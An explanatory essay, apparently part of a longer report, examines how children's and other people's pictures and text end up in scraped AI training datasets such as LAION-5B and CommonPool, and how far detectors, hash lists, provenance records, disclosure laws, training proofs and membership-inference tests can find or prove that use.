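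Ages are probably harder to estimate from scraped pictures than from NIST's. Several algorithms did worse on NIST's border photographs than on office portraits. The border photographs come from webcams and show more turned heads and lower contrast. Even good pictures give inconsistent estimates. NIST ran the algorithms on almost 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000 in nearly the same pose. The estimates typically changed by a year or more from one day's picture to the next, and the algorithms tended to overestimate his age. An algorithm that overestimates ages would miss teenagers in a search for minors.

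### One billion pictures

The software can also mistake young-looking adults for children. A curator looking for children would count that as a false positive, and a child mistaken for an adult as a false negative. NIST's reports instead count a minor who passes for an adult as a false positive, because its tests screen for adults.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dataset contains one billion pictures of people, 1 percent of them children. A detector finds 90 percent of the children and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults.

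| | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Adults | 49.5 million | 940.5 million | 990 million |
| All | 58.5 million | 941.5 million | 1 billion |

The detector correctly classifies about 90 percent of children and 95 percent of adults, but only about 15 percent of the pictures it flags as showing children actually do. Adults outnumber children 99 to 1 in this dataset, so the roughly 5 percent of adults flagged by mistake outnumber the children flagged correctly.

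If the curator only wants to remove children, it can delete all 58.5 million flagged pictures and lose less than 6 percent of its data, and few of the adults would complain about being left out. But if it wants to write to parents, or tell a regulator how many children it holds, the detector is wrong about five of every six flagged pictures. People could check these by eye. At five seconds each, that would take about 40 people working for a year, which a large company could afford. But they would still miss the million children whom the detector didn't flag, who are among the other 941.5 million pictures. Human Rights Watch's researchers found children by eye among a few thousand entries, and people notice things that software overlooks, such as a school uniform, but no one can check a billion pictures that way.

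Real software can have an even lower share of correct flags. Under the Challenge 25 rule, which flags anyone estimated to be under 25, the Regula algorithm caught nearly all the minors in NIST's office portraits. It also flagged 12.6 percent of adults between 18 and 71, assuming equal numbers at every age. On the same billion pictures, it would flag about 125 million adults and almost 10 million children, so about 7 percent of its flags would be correct.

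The detector's flags would be much more accurate on a set of pictures with a higher proportion of children. If half the people in a million pictures from school websites are children, the illustrative detector flags 450,000 children and 25,000 adults, so about 95 percent of its flags are correct. Site lists and detectors therefore work better together, as long as the lists include sites where adults post pictures of children.

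### When somebody already has a list

Dataset searches have worked fairly well for only one kind of protected content, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because specialist organisations already keep lists of known images. They store these images as hashes, short codes that software computes from a picture. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, since changing a single pixel changes the whole code. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. Software can use either kind to check a picture against a list without anyone looking at it.

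*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) describes the search of LAION-5B that led LAION to withdraw the dataset. Thiel used both kinds of hash, image-classification software, and a search for pictures similar to those that had matched. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the dataset. PhotoDNA matched 27 pictures at first. A search for similar ones produced 2,773 candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, more than three times as many as in the first pass.

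The Stanford team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outside parties had validated, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The team examined about 32 million entries, well under 1 percent of the dataset, and called its count "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The researchers did not view the images. They reported the matches to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed them where it could, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains.

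LAION then cleaned the dataset. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with the image hashes it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. Other holders of the old dataset can compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B, the new release, and delete any entries missing from the new release. They cannot tell from this which links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries.

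The removal worked because other people had already done the hard part of recognising and recording the images. Exact matching also produces hardly any false matches, and nobody had to weigh interests or ask whether a parent might have agreed. But LAION overstates the result when it calls 2,236 an upper bound on the suspected links in the original dataset and writes that this refutes much larger estimates. The number is an upper bound only on links to images that the organisations already knew about. Unreported images would not match, and neither would altered copies, because LAION used cryptographic hashes.

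Besides using the hash list, LAION deleted about 65 million entries that scored very high on an automatic test for pornography and had suspicious words in their text, or about 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep abuse images out of a web-scale dataset, and it advises other curators to obtain hash lists.

No organisation keeps a list of birthday photographs, and compiling one would mean collecting pictures that families want left alone. The 399 links from Human Rights Watch were effectively a small list of this kind, and LAION could remove them because somebody had already found them. Schools could produce larger lists by hashing every picture of a pupil that they had ever posted and sending curators only the hashes. The girl's school could do this for the swimming photograph, and her family would not have to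 send anyone another picture of her. Perceptual hashes would be best because they can still match pictures that other websites have shrunk.

### Searching everyone to protect a few

Software has to analyse every face to find the pictures that show children, and 99 percent of the faces in the illustrative dataset belong to adults. It also has to read every caption to find the ones that reveal an illness. A curator that tries to protect people in this way gains new information about them, such as an estimated age or a probable religion.

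Information that helps people find someone in a dataset can also be misused. CommonPool's curators published the position of each detected face so that the download program could blur it, but Hong and colleagues note that the same positions let anyone cut the faces out. They also warn that strangers could misuse the search tool LAION offered people for finding their own pictures. A file listing every picture flagged as showing a child would be worse still. Even the auditors faced this problem, because they had to look people up to confirm that résumés described real people. They kept the images on a secure server and altered the examples they published so that nobody could trace them.

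How serious the objection is depends on what the software looks for. Software can estimate someone's age without identifying them. As Hanaoka and colleagues explain, age estimation produces a number from one picture, after which the operator can delete the picture, whereas face recognition compares two pictures to establish whether they show the same person. A curator who used the estimate once and discarded it would learn very little about anyone. The FTC accepted a similar trade-off in its policy on age checks. Religion and sexual orientation are different because a face does not reveal them, and software that guessed them from faces would mostly give strangers unfounded labels. The filters that the EDPB expects for such data should therefore look for what the text or the scene discloses.

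Curators can exclude whole sources, such as preschools, patients' forums and the main hosts of family blogs, without analysing any faces, and parents can check the list of excluded sites. But this removes a lot of harmless material and still misses pictures that have spread to other sites. The "Safe for Kids" list would have removed thousands of pictures of model aircraft, toys and cartoons, and a ban on every large blog host would remove family blogs along with many recipes and essays by adults who want to be read. Of the 168 résumés that the auditors confirmed, 134 were on three domains belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, so a rule against job sites would have missed them. A ban on school websites would likewise miss a class photograph that somebody had pinned to Pinterest.

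Excluding sources still seems the right place to start, because it is the only one of these methods that does not require examining the people it is meant to protect. Many children will remain, as the gap between 14 and 6,000 suggests, so a curator also needs a detector and should delete doubtful pictures without trying to settle each case. A developer that does not need faces can avoid guessing ages by blurring or dropping every face it detects. The detector will miss some faces, though, and blurring does not hide everything about a person. Models trained on CommonPool with blurred faces could still classify race and gender much better than chance.

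## Can records of a dataset's origin show that consent was given?

Using software to find children in a finished dataset involves guesswork based on pictures and captions. A curator could avoid some of that guesswork by recording each picture's history, known as its provenance, from the start. For the photograph of the girl at the swimming carnival, a curator might record the web address it came from, the licence the photographer granted, whether the school's website allowed crawlers, and whether the girl's parents agreed to the use.

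A curator can record a photo's web address, its licence and the website's rules for crawlers without contacting the girl's family. The address comes with the download, the photographer grants the licence, and whoever runs the website sets the crawler rules. Her parents' consent is a separate entry, which only someone who has asked them can fill in. Curators of scraped datasets keep poor records even of the other three.

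### What a table of links leaves out

Some of the researchers who audited CommonPool for private information also studied how the owners of its pictures refuse permission to reuse them. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) took subsets of 12.8 million and 128 million entries and kept only the entries with English captions. They could still download about 48 million pictures from the larger subset.

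They searched the captions, the writing inside the pictures and the data embedded in the files for copyright notices. They found 1.22 million entries with at least one, or 2.55 percent, which suggests about 122 million in the whole dataset. The three searches hardly overlapped, and a curator who read only the captions would have found about one in twelve of them.

Watermarks are more common and harder to find. Lee and colleagues found watermarks on 106 of 955 random pictures from CommonPool, so the true share is probably between 9 and 13 percent. In a standard test, one detector found 96 percent of the watermarked pictures, and 97 percent of its detections were correct. On the CommonPool pictures it found 52 percent, and only 43 percent of its detections were correct, largely because such tools mistake other writing for a watermark. LAION-5B's rows include a watermark score, but at the usual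 threshold it missed about half of the pictures that the researchers had labelled by hand as watermarked.

Two researchers read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures. About 60 percent of the pictures from these domains came from sites that prohibit scraping, and a third came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use. These domains account for about 45 percent of the downloadable English entries, and smaller sites may have different terms.

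The audit also found that CommonPool records the address of each picture file but not of the page on which the picture appeared, and the two often belong to different companies. A school might run its own website but store its photographs with Amazon, whose terms do not show what the school allows. Among the pictures from the top 50 domains, 27 percent came from delivery networks, which store copies of files for other websites, and another 19 percent came from website hosts. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators publish the page address too. That would also help parents, who may know the address of the preschool's website but are unlikely to know which company stores its pictures.

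Licences are unreliable for text as well. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024). On the popular websites that distribute them, more than 70 percent of the licences were missing and more than half of those listed were wrong. Even a correct licence, watermark or copyright notice records only what the owner of a work wants, and the people in a photograph have no comparable mark to put on it.

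### Why a site's refusal often comes too late

The third kind of record, the site's wishes, is usually a robots.txt file, a short text file at a fixed address on the website. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each one should not visit. An asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. A well-behaved crawler reads this file first and follows the rules that apply to it, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) points out that a site can use the file only to let a crawler in or keep it out, not to allow, say, only non-commercial models.

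A school that wants to keep AI developers out must therefore know what their crawlers are called. Many sites now name OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in their robots.txt files. According to Lee and colleagues, 93 percent of the CommonPool entries whose picture host mentions GPTBot in that file came from hosts that block it completely. Where the file has a rule for all other crawlers, only 4 percent of entries came from hosts that block those. The program that downloads CommonPool's pictures does not check robots.txt. Even if it did, it would find most of these hosts open to it, because it does not use an AI crawler's name by default.

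A more serious limit is that robots.txt governs only visits. A crawler reads it before copying a page, so a school that changes the file in 2024 can turn away crawlers from then on but cannot recall a copy that Common Crawl made in 2019. CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, and OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023, so every refusal that names GPTBot came after the snapshots. Common Crawl does not change its old snapshots, so a curator who builds a dataset from them today gets the pages without the later refusals. The curator could check each address against the site's current robots.txt file and drop what the site now refuses, but the protocol does not require this.

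Lee and colleagues found that about 314,000 of the entries in their smaller subset came from hosts that now block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, even though Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. They suggest that the owners added the block after Common Crawl had archived their pages. That probably explains many of these entries, but others may have a different explanation. The researchers read the robots.txt file on the site that stores the picture, while CCBot would have read the one on the site that displayed it. If a blog shows a picture stored on Pinterest's servers, the blog's robots.txt determines whether Common Crawl archives the page, and Pinterest's has no effect.

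*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others at the Data Provenance Initiative, audited 14,000 web domains behind three large collections of training text and found that refusals grew rapidly between 2023 and 2024. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5 percent of all the text in one of these collections, C4, and 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A site's terms of service often conflicted with its robots.txt file. Longpre and colleagues also warned that site administrators control both, and they are often not the people who made the content.

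Later work suggests that even administrators often do not make the choice. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German site he could reach from Common Crawl's lists in October 2026, almost 3.45 million sites. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. To find out who had written each refusal, he compared the files with web platforms' standard templates and looked for identical copies.

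In the Czech Republic, 78 percent of the refusals of AI training were defaults that companies had set for their customers, and in Slovakia 71 percent were. Most came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which began refusing on its customers' behalf around August 2026. About 60 percent of Czech Shoptet shops carry the refusal. Where owners have to switch a refusal on themselves, at most 2.1 percent of a company's customers do so. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, defaults made up only 15 to 20 percent of refusals, and the largest group was files that each appeared on only one site. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". He checked his classification against labels that a language model had assigned without seeing his results, and the two agreed on 299 of 300 sites.

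The same study shows that Common Crawl's lists undercount refusals, because sites that block CCBot rarely appear on them. Lawenda therefore also drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Common Crawl's list misses about a third of Slovak refusals. Among the sites he could reach, 2.9 percent of those on the list refused, compared with 4.8 percent of those missing from it.

If a shop owner has never opened her website's settings, her robots.txt file is not evidence of what she wants, whether it blocks crawlers or allows them. It is also not evidence of consent for a child in one of the shop's photographs, since the owner may not have asked the child's parents. The EDPB is therefore right that a missing refusal is not consent. A default refusal can still protect the child, because it keeps out crawlers that obey the file regardless of who wrote it, and a platform for school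 websites could protect many children by changing one setting.

### What developers must now publish

Outsiders cannot examine most companies' training data, so lawmakers in the EU and California have begun to require public descriptions of it. Both laws are in force as of late 2026, but neither requires developers to report whether the people in their data consented.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians and released since the start of 2022. It lists twelve topics to cover but supplies no form.

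| Topic | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; for the developer's own scraping, the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Sites' refusals | Steps taken to respect copyright owners' refusals | No entry |
| Personal data | Yes or no for data from the developer's own users; otherwise an example of what a general description may mention | Whether the datasets include "personal information" |
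| Consent of people in the data | No entry | No entry |
| Children | No entry, though developers must describe how they remove illegal content such as child abuse images | No entry |

Parents in Perth would learn little about the preschool's mural photograph from the EU summary. If the developer itself scraped the preschool's website, it must list only the top 10 percent of domains by content scraped, which are unlikely to include a preschool's. Smaller companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If the picture came through a public dataset such as LAION-5B, the developer need only name the dataset. For pictures under a commercial licence, it only has to tick a box for the type of material, so the public learns least about the best-documented data. The European Commission recommends that developers answer questions about domains missing from the list, but this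 is voluntary and aimed mainly at copyright owners.

The Commission explains in its notice that the summary may help people in the data use their rights, but does not replace the information the GDPR requires. The Commission kept the form short to protect trade secrets, and the law requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary". The AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were used.

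The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

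Companies were slow to comply before then. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded all five on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss public project, did best, with an A for transparency. When answering whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all laws on personal information. They gave the document a D.

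On the day enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covered many more summaries, including some from Anthropic and Mistral. Most developers stated that they had used Common Crawl but not which snapshots. Anyone can search a snapshot for a preschool's website, but only if they know which snapshot to search. The lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one, and cites press reports saying that the AI Office is investigating.

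California's question about personal information sounds more useful than anything in the EU form, but its definition of the term excludes publicly available information, which weakens it. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, takes that definition from the state's Consumer Privacy Act. A developer that took a girl's picture from a school's open website could argue that it holds no personal information about her and answer "no". The developer must still give the sources or owners of its datasets, but the law allows a "high-level summary".

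OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published documentation under the law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) rates Anthropic's as the most detailed and concludes that none is specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

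Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn the law, arguing that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, that its text is too vague, and that rivals could learn from even a partial list of xAI's sources. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI, so the duty to publish summaries still applies. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with California on the First Amendment question. It argued in a brief that courts should review such laws leniently because accurate information helps people choose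 products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

### Can a developer prove which data it used?

Readers have to trust the developer that a published summary is accurate. Researchers have worked on ways to prove that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. In most of these, the developer first commits to a dataset by publishing a cryptographic hash of all of it, so that anyone checking the data against the hash could detect a later substitution. The developer then has to show that the model was trained on the data that produced the hash.

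One way for a developer to show what data it used is to hand over a training transcript. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud have the developer give a checker the data in the order it was used, the code, and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The developer also has to fix its random choices by a method it cannot tamper with. The checker can then start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether the result is close to the next copy. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the checker repeats only some stretches and uses a less demanding test on the rest. This test checks whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data the developer lists for the stretch before it, as it should, because a model usually does slightly better on examples it has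 just seen.

The researchers tested this mainly on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that is tiny by current standards. The checker needs access to the data and the saved models, which companies guard closely, and enough computing power to repeat some of the training. The checker would probably catch a developer that secretly added a great deal of data, but would find it much harder to catch one that added a few hundred family photographs, because so few examples barely change the model.

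Trusted hardware avoids showing the data to a checker. Intel, Nvidia and others make processors that can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. When training ends, the processor signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, the data and the finished model, with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Duddu and colleagues demonstrated this for small models in *Laminator* (2024). The method should scale better than the others because the processor does ordinary training at close to normal speed. However, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the sealed area, as researchers have repeatedly done with earlier designs.

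A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the training procedure on the committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the data or the model. Nobody has to trust a chip, and the security rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, but producing the proof is very slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 pictures at a time. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, although a checker could verify the result in a fraction of a second. At that speed, proving the first 237,000 steps of Stable Diffusion's training would take almost seven years, and Stable Diffusion is a far larger network that learns from many more pictures per step.

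Faster methods may solve the problem of scale, but they will not show whether the people in a dataset consented. If LAION had published a hash of its table in 2022, and a developer had proved beyond doubt that it trained on exactly those pictures, the proof would have shown that the picture of the two sisters in Santa Catarina was on the list, but not whether their parents had agreed.

A developer could try to add consent to the proof by having the person in each picture digitally sign the entry, then proving that it used no entry without a valid signature. But a signature shows only that somebody with a certain key signed. If a mother signs for her daughter, someone must first have checked that the key belongs to the mother and that the girl in the picture is her daughter. Nobody can issue a key to a person who has not been identified.

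These proofs are more useful for showing what a developer left out of a dataset. If a school sent a developer perceptual hashes of its pupils' photographs, the developer could prove that none of them matches a picture in the dataset it committed to, without revealing the dataset. Proving that a developer has removed data from a model it already trained is a separate problem.

### Copies travel without their records

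Even a good record helps only those who still have it. Researchers and companies copy datasets, clean them, merge them with others and rename them, and a note that the original curator adds later does not reach the copies.

Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web without asking them. DukeMTMC contained video of more than 2,000 people walking across the Duke University campus in North Carolina. Microsoft and Duke withdrew the datasets in 2019 after public criticism. To study what followed, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third one in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021).

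They found that researchers kept using both datasets after the withdrawal. Copies were still available on file-sharing sites, and other groups had already published cleaned or relabelled versions under new names. Someone who downloaded one of these versions might never learn that Duke or Microsoft had withdrawn the original. Licence restrictions were lost in the same way. Microsoft had released its photographs for non-commercial research, but some developers offered models trained on them under licences that allowed commercial use.

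Datasets made of links lose the pictures that websites delete, but the table of links can be copied as easily as any other file. Lee and colleagues report that CommonPool had been downloaded more than two million times by July 2025. The curator has no list of who holds copies, so could not tell them if a family changed its mind.

### A dataset with consent on file

Sony AI, by contrast, obtained participants' consent to use their pictures in its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described the dataset in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature* in November 2025. Participants were paid and supplied details such as their age and ancestry themselves. They can later withdraw their consent, and Sony then removes their pictures.

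All of this is possible because Sony knows who the participants are. If someone withdraws, Sony can find and remove their pictures without asking for another photograph. An auditor with access to the consent records could contact a sample of the participants and ask whether they agreed. No auditor could do this for LAION-5B, however carefully LAION had recorded its sources. Like LAION, though, Sony cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and has to rely on them to do so when asked.

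FHIBE is much smaller than scraped datasets. LAION-5B has about 570,000 entries for every picture in FHIBE. Sony made FHIBE mainly to test whether models treat groups of people differently, which takes thousands of pictures, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers used billions for training. A company with enough money could extend the method to a much larger set, but it would have to find, inform and pay each new person. All of FHIBE's participants are adults, so Sony never had to establish who could agree on a child's behalf, or ask the child again at eighteen.

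## Can testing a model show whose data it was trained on?

Sony can check its files to answer a question about consent. Most scraped datasets come with no such files, and a developer may refuse to show its data at all. An outsider who can use the finished model can still try to test whether it was trained on a particular record. Unlike proofs of training, which a developer supplies, these tests can sometimes work without the developer's help.

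Tests for whose data a model was trained on depend on memorization, meaning the model has retained a particular training example closely enough for someone to reproduce or detect it. A model that has learned only what birthday parties usually look like holds no information about any particular child's party.

### Reproducing a record and recognising one

An extraction test shows that a model can output a record from its training data. Suppose a text generator completed the caption of the Perth mural photograph with both boys' full names, their ages and their preschool. Human Rights Watch could not find these details anywhere else online, so the developer could hardly call the output a coincidence. A judge or a parent would easily understand this result, but it would also harm the boys, because other people could get the same output.

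Membership inference can work even if the model never outputs the record, which might be a family blog post, for example. A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the post, then averages these logarithms. This average, the mean log-likelihood, is higher for text that the model predicts better.

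A high average may only mean that the post is predictable, as a list of school holidays would be. The tester therefore repeats the measurement with a reference model, ideally one that differs only in that nobody trained it on the post, and subtracts:

score(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

Here d is the post, and L is its mean log-likelihood under each model. If the target model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, that token contributes log 0.30 − log 0.20, or about 0.41. Real differences are usually far smaller. For an image generator, a tester can instead compare how accurately the two models estimate the noise added to a picture.

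The tester then picks a threshold and reports every record that scores above it as used. The true-positive rate is the share of used records reported as used, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused records reported as used. Raising the threshold lowers both. A test meant to support an accusation needs a very low false-positive rate, so researchers often measure the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is only 1 percent.

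Membership tests and extraction tests measure different things. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) used membership scores to choose the true continuation of a training text from a set of candidates. Most scores did about as well as choosing the candidate with the highest probability under the model. The paper also cites earlier work in which the records easiest to detect were not reliably the easiest to extract. A family could therefore get a negative result from one test and a positive result from the other.

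### Why a high score does not prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference cannot provide convincing evidence against the developer of a large commercial model. To know how often a test would wrongly accuse the developer, a tester must know how such models score a record they were not trained on. Finding out would mean training many models in the same way but without that record. The tester does not know what else was in the training data, often does not know the training procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training.

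Researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate on other records instead, often using articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model cannot have seen. These articles mention newer events, so the model may score them differently for that reason alone. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff, but this limits the test to a few weeks of material, and the developer may have copied the website in question long before then.

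Even with a perfect set of comparison records, a tester can misjudge the false positive rate for a particular record. For example, randomness in training might lead half of all models trained without a certain blog post to predict it easily, while all of them predict every other unseen post poorly. A tester who measured false positives on the other posts would find none, although the true rate for this post would be 50 percent.

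Another method tests whether a model gives a published text a higher probability than drafts its author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also affects what other people write online. In their example, J.K. Rowling draws her hero's name at random from a list and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it was trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. This objection is weaker for a text about a two-year-old's birthday party, since strangers rarely write about one, but the other objections apply equally to families.

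The argument leaves room for some proofs, and Zhang and colleagues describe three that they consider sound. In one, the data's owner plants a canary, a random string with no other purpose. A school could choose a nine-digit number at random for each page and hide it in the page's code. Later it would compare the probability the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to other numbers the school might have chosen. If the model had not been trained on the real number, that number's rank among N candidates would be random, so its chance of landing in the top k would be at most k/N. A test that required the real number to rank in the top 10 of 1,000 would therefore have a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent, and it would not require retraining the model.

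Owners can also watermark their text. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then writes or rewrites the text so that it uses green words slightly more often than normal. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to overuse green words, which a statistical test can detect. In the work that Zhang and colleagues cite, the watermark was detectable when as little as 5 percent of the training text carried it, but a preschool's pages would be a tiny fraction of a web-scale dataset.

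The remaining way to prove that a model was trained on someone's data is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce that data. The output must be long and unusual enough that the model would almost never produce it by chance, given how many other passages could plausibly follow the same short prompt. The usual rule of thumb is about 50 tokens, or two or three sentences. A caption with a child's first name and age is much shorter, and a model might guess it.

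Canaries and watermarks also have to be in place before the data is scraped. They could help a school building a new website, but not the families whose pictures were already in LAION-5B. A low false-positive rate does not ensure that the test will detect anything, since a model may retain very little of a number that appeared only once in its training data.

### A coin flip for every document

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model retains of something after training on it once, using a comparison that outsiders normally cannot make. The study used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about one billion parameters (weights) from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data, recipe and intermediate versions of its models.

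The institute had trained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then on 50 billion more in a final stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated the final stage from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, but swapped in documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair were similar in source, length and how predictable they were to the original model. The researchers randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The reference model was the institute's own, which had been trained on neither document in any pair.

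The main result comes from 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the chosen document once. Any document that shared more than 40 consecutive words with the earlier training data had been removed. In 85 percent of these pairs, the included document scored higher than its partner. The average gap was 0.0221, which means that the model gave each token of an included document a probability about 2 percent higher than it otherwise would have. The gap is small, but it is consistent enough to show beyond reasonable doubt that training on a document once leaves a trace in the model.

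However, the trace rarely identifies a document. With one threshold for all documents, set to give a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test detected 3.8 percent of the included documents, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. Scores vary for many reasons besides inclusion, and that variation was larger than the effect of training on a document once. An improved score that allows for the noise in each document raised detection to 8.8 percent.

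Detection depended strongly on the type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic score detected 52 percent of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Captions are short too, but the experiment did not include them.

The results also depended on the reference model. The institute had rerun the final stage with the same data in a different order, and this version was almost as good a reference as the exact twin. Testing worked much less well when the only reference was the published model from before the final stage. With no reference, no method caught more than 1.6 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

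Repetition made papers much easier to detect. The researchers inserted some scientific papers between 2 and 32 times, and the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test detected 6 percent of papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent at four copies and 79 percent at eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for most numbers of copies. They suggest that a picture or story that many websites have copied is easier to detect than one that appeared on a single family blog. Removing duplicates, which the French data protection authority recommends to limit memorization, therefore probably makes it harder to show that the developer used the record.

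Companies usually turn a raw model into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences. Banaei and colleagues put both versions of their model through the institute's full recipe for this, and 89 percent of the average effect survived. But the effect shifted between documents, so one that stood out before this further training often no longer did afterwards. The model also forgot much of what it saw during the final stage itself, where documents inserted early kept at most about a fifth of their initial effect by the end.

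The experiment covers one small model and one late stage of training. Most scraped text enters a model during a much longer earlier stage, which the researchers could not afford to repeat. They also placed each inserted document at the start of one of the model's reading windows, which may have made it easier to detect, and they planned several of the analyses after the main experiment. Larger models tend to memorize more, but the result for a current commercial model could be better or worse. The researchers also had a nearly ideal comparison, an exact twin of the model, which nobody outside a company has for that company's model.

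### What a positive result is worth to one family

Suppose 1,000 parents each believe that a developer trained on a post about their child, and 100 of them are right. A test like this one, with a 3.8 percent true-positive rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate, would give positive results for about 4 of those 100 parents and about 9 of the other 900. Only about 4 of the 13 positive results, or roughly 30 percent, would be correct.

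The figure would be 79 percent if half the parents were right, but under 1 percent if only one in 500 were. In the original example, the improved score would bring the figure to about half. Families rarely know which of these situations they are in, because that depends on how much of the web the developer copied.

A parent would learn even less from a negative result, because the test misses most of the documents that the developer did use. Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual training documents while keeping the expected share of false identifications to 5 percent. Even when half the candidates had been in the training data, they identified none of them with the basic score and about 54 out of 4,832 with the improved one.

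### Why a children's site is easier to test

The owner of a website where children publish stories has a much better chance of detecting its use in training than a single parent has with one child's page, because the owner can average over many pages. In the experiment, the gap between an included document and its partner averaged 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs, so the noise in a single pair is larger than the effect. Averaging over m pairs divides the noise by the square root of m. With 13 pairs, it falls to about 0.0086, and the effect is about 2.6 times as large as the noise.

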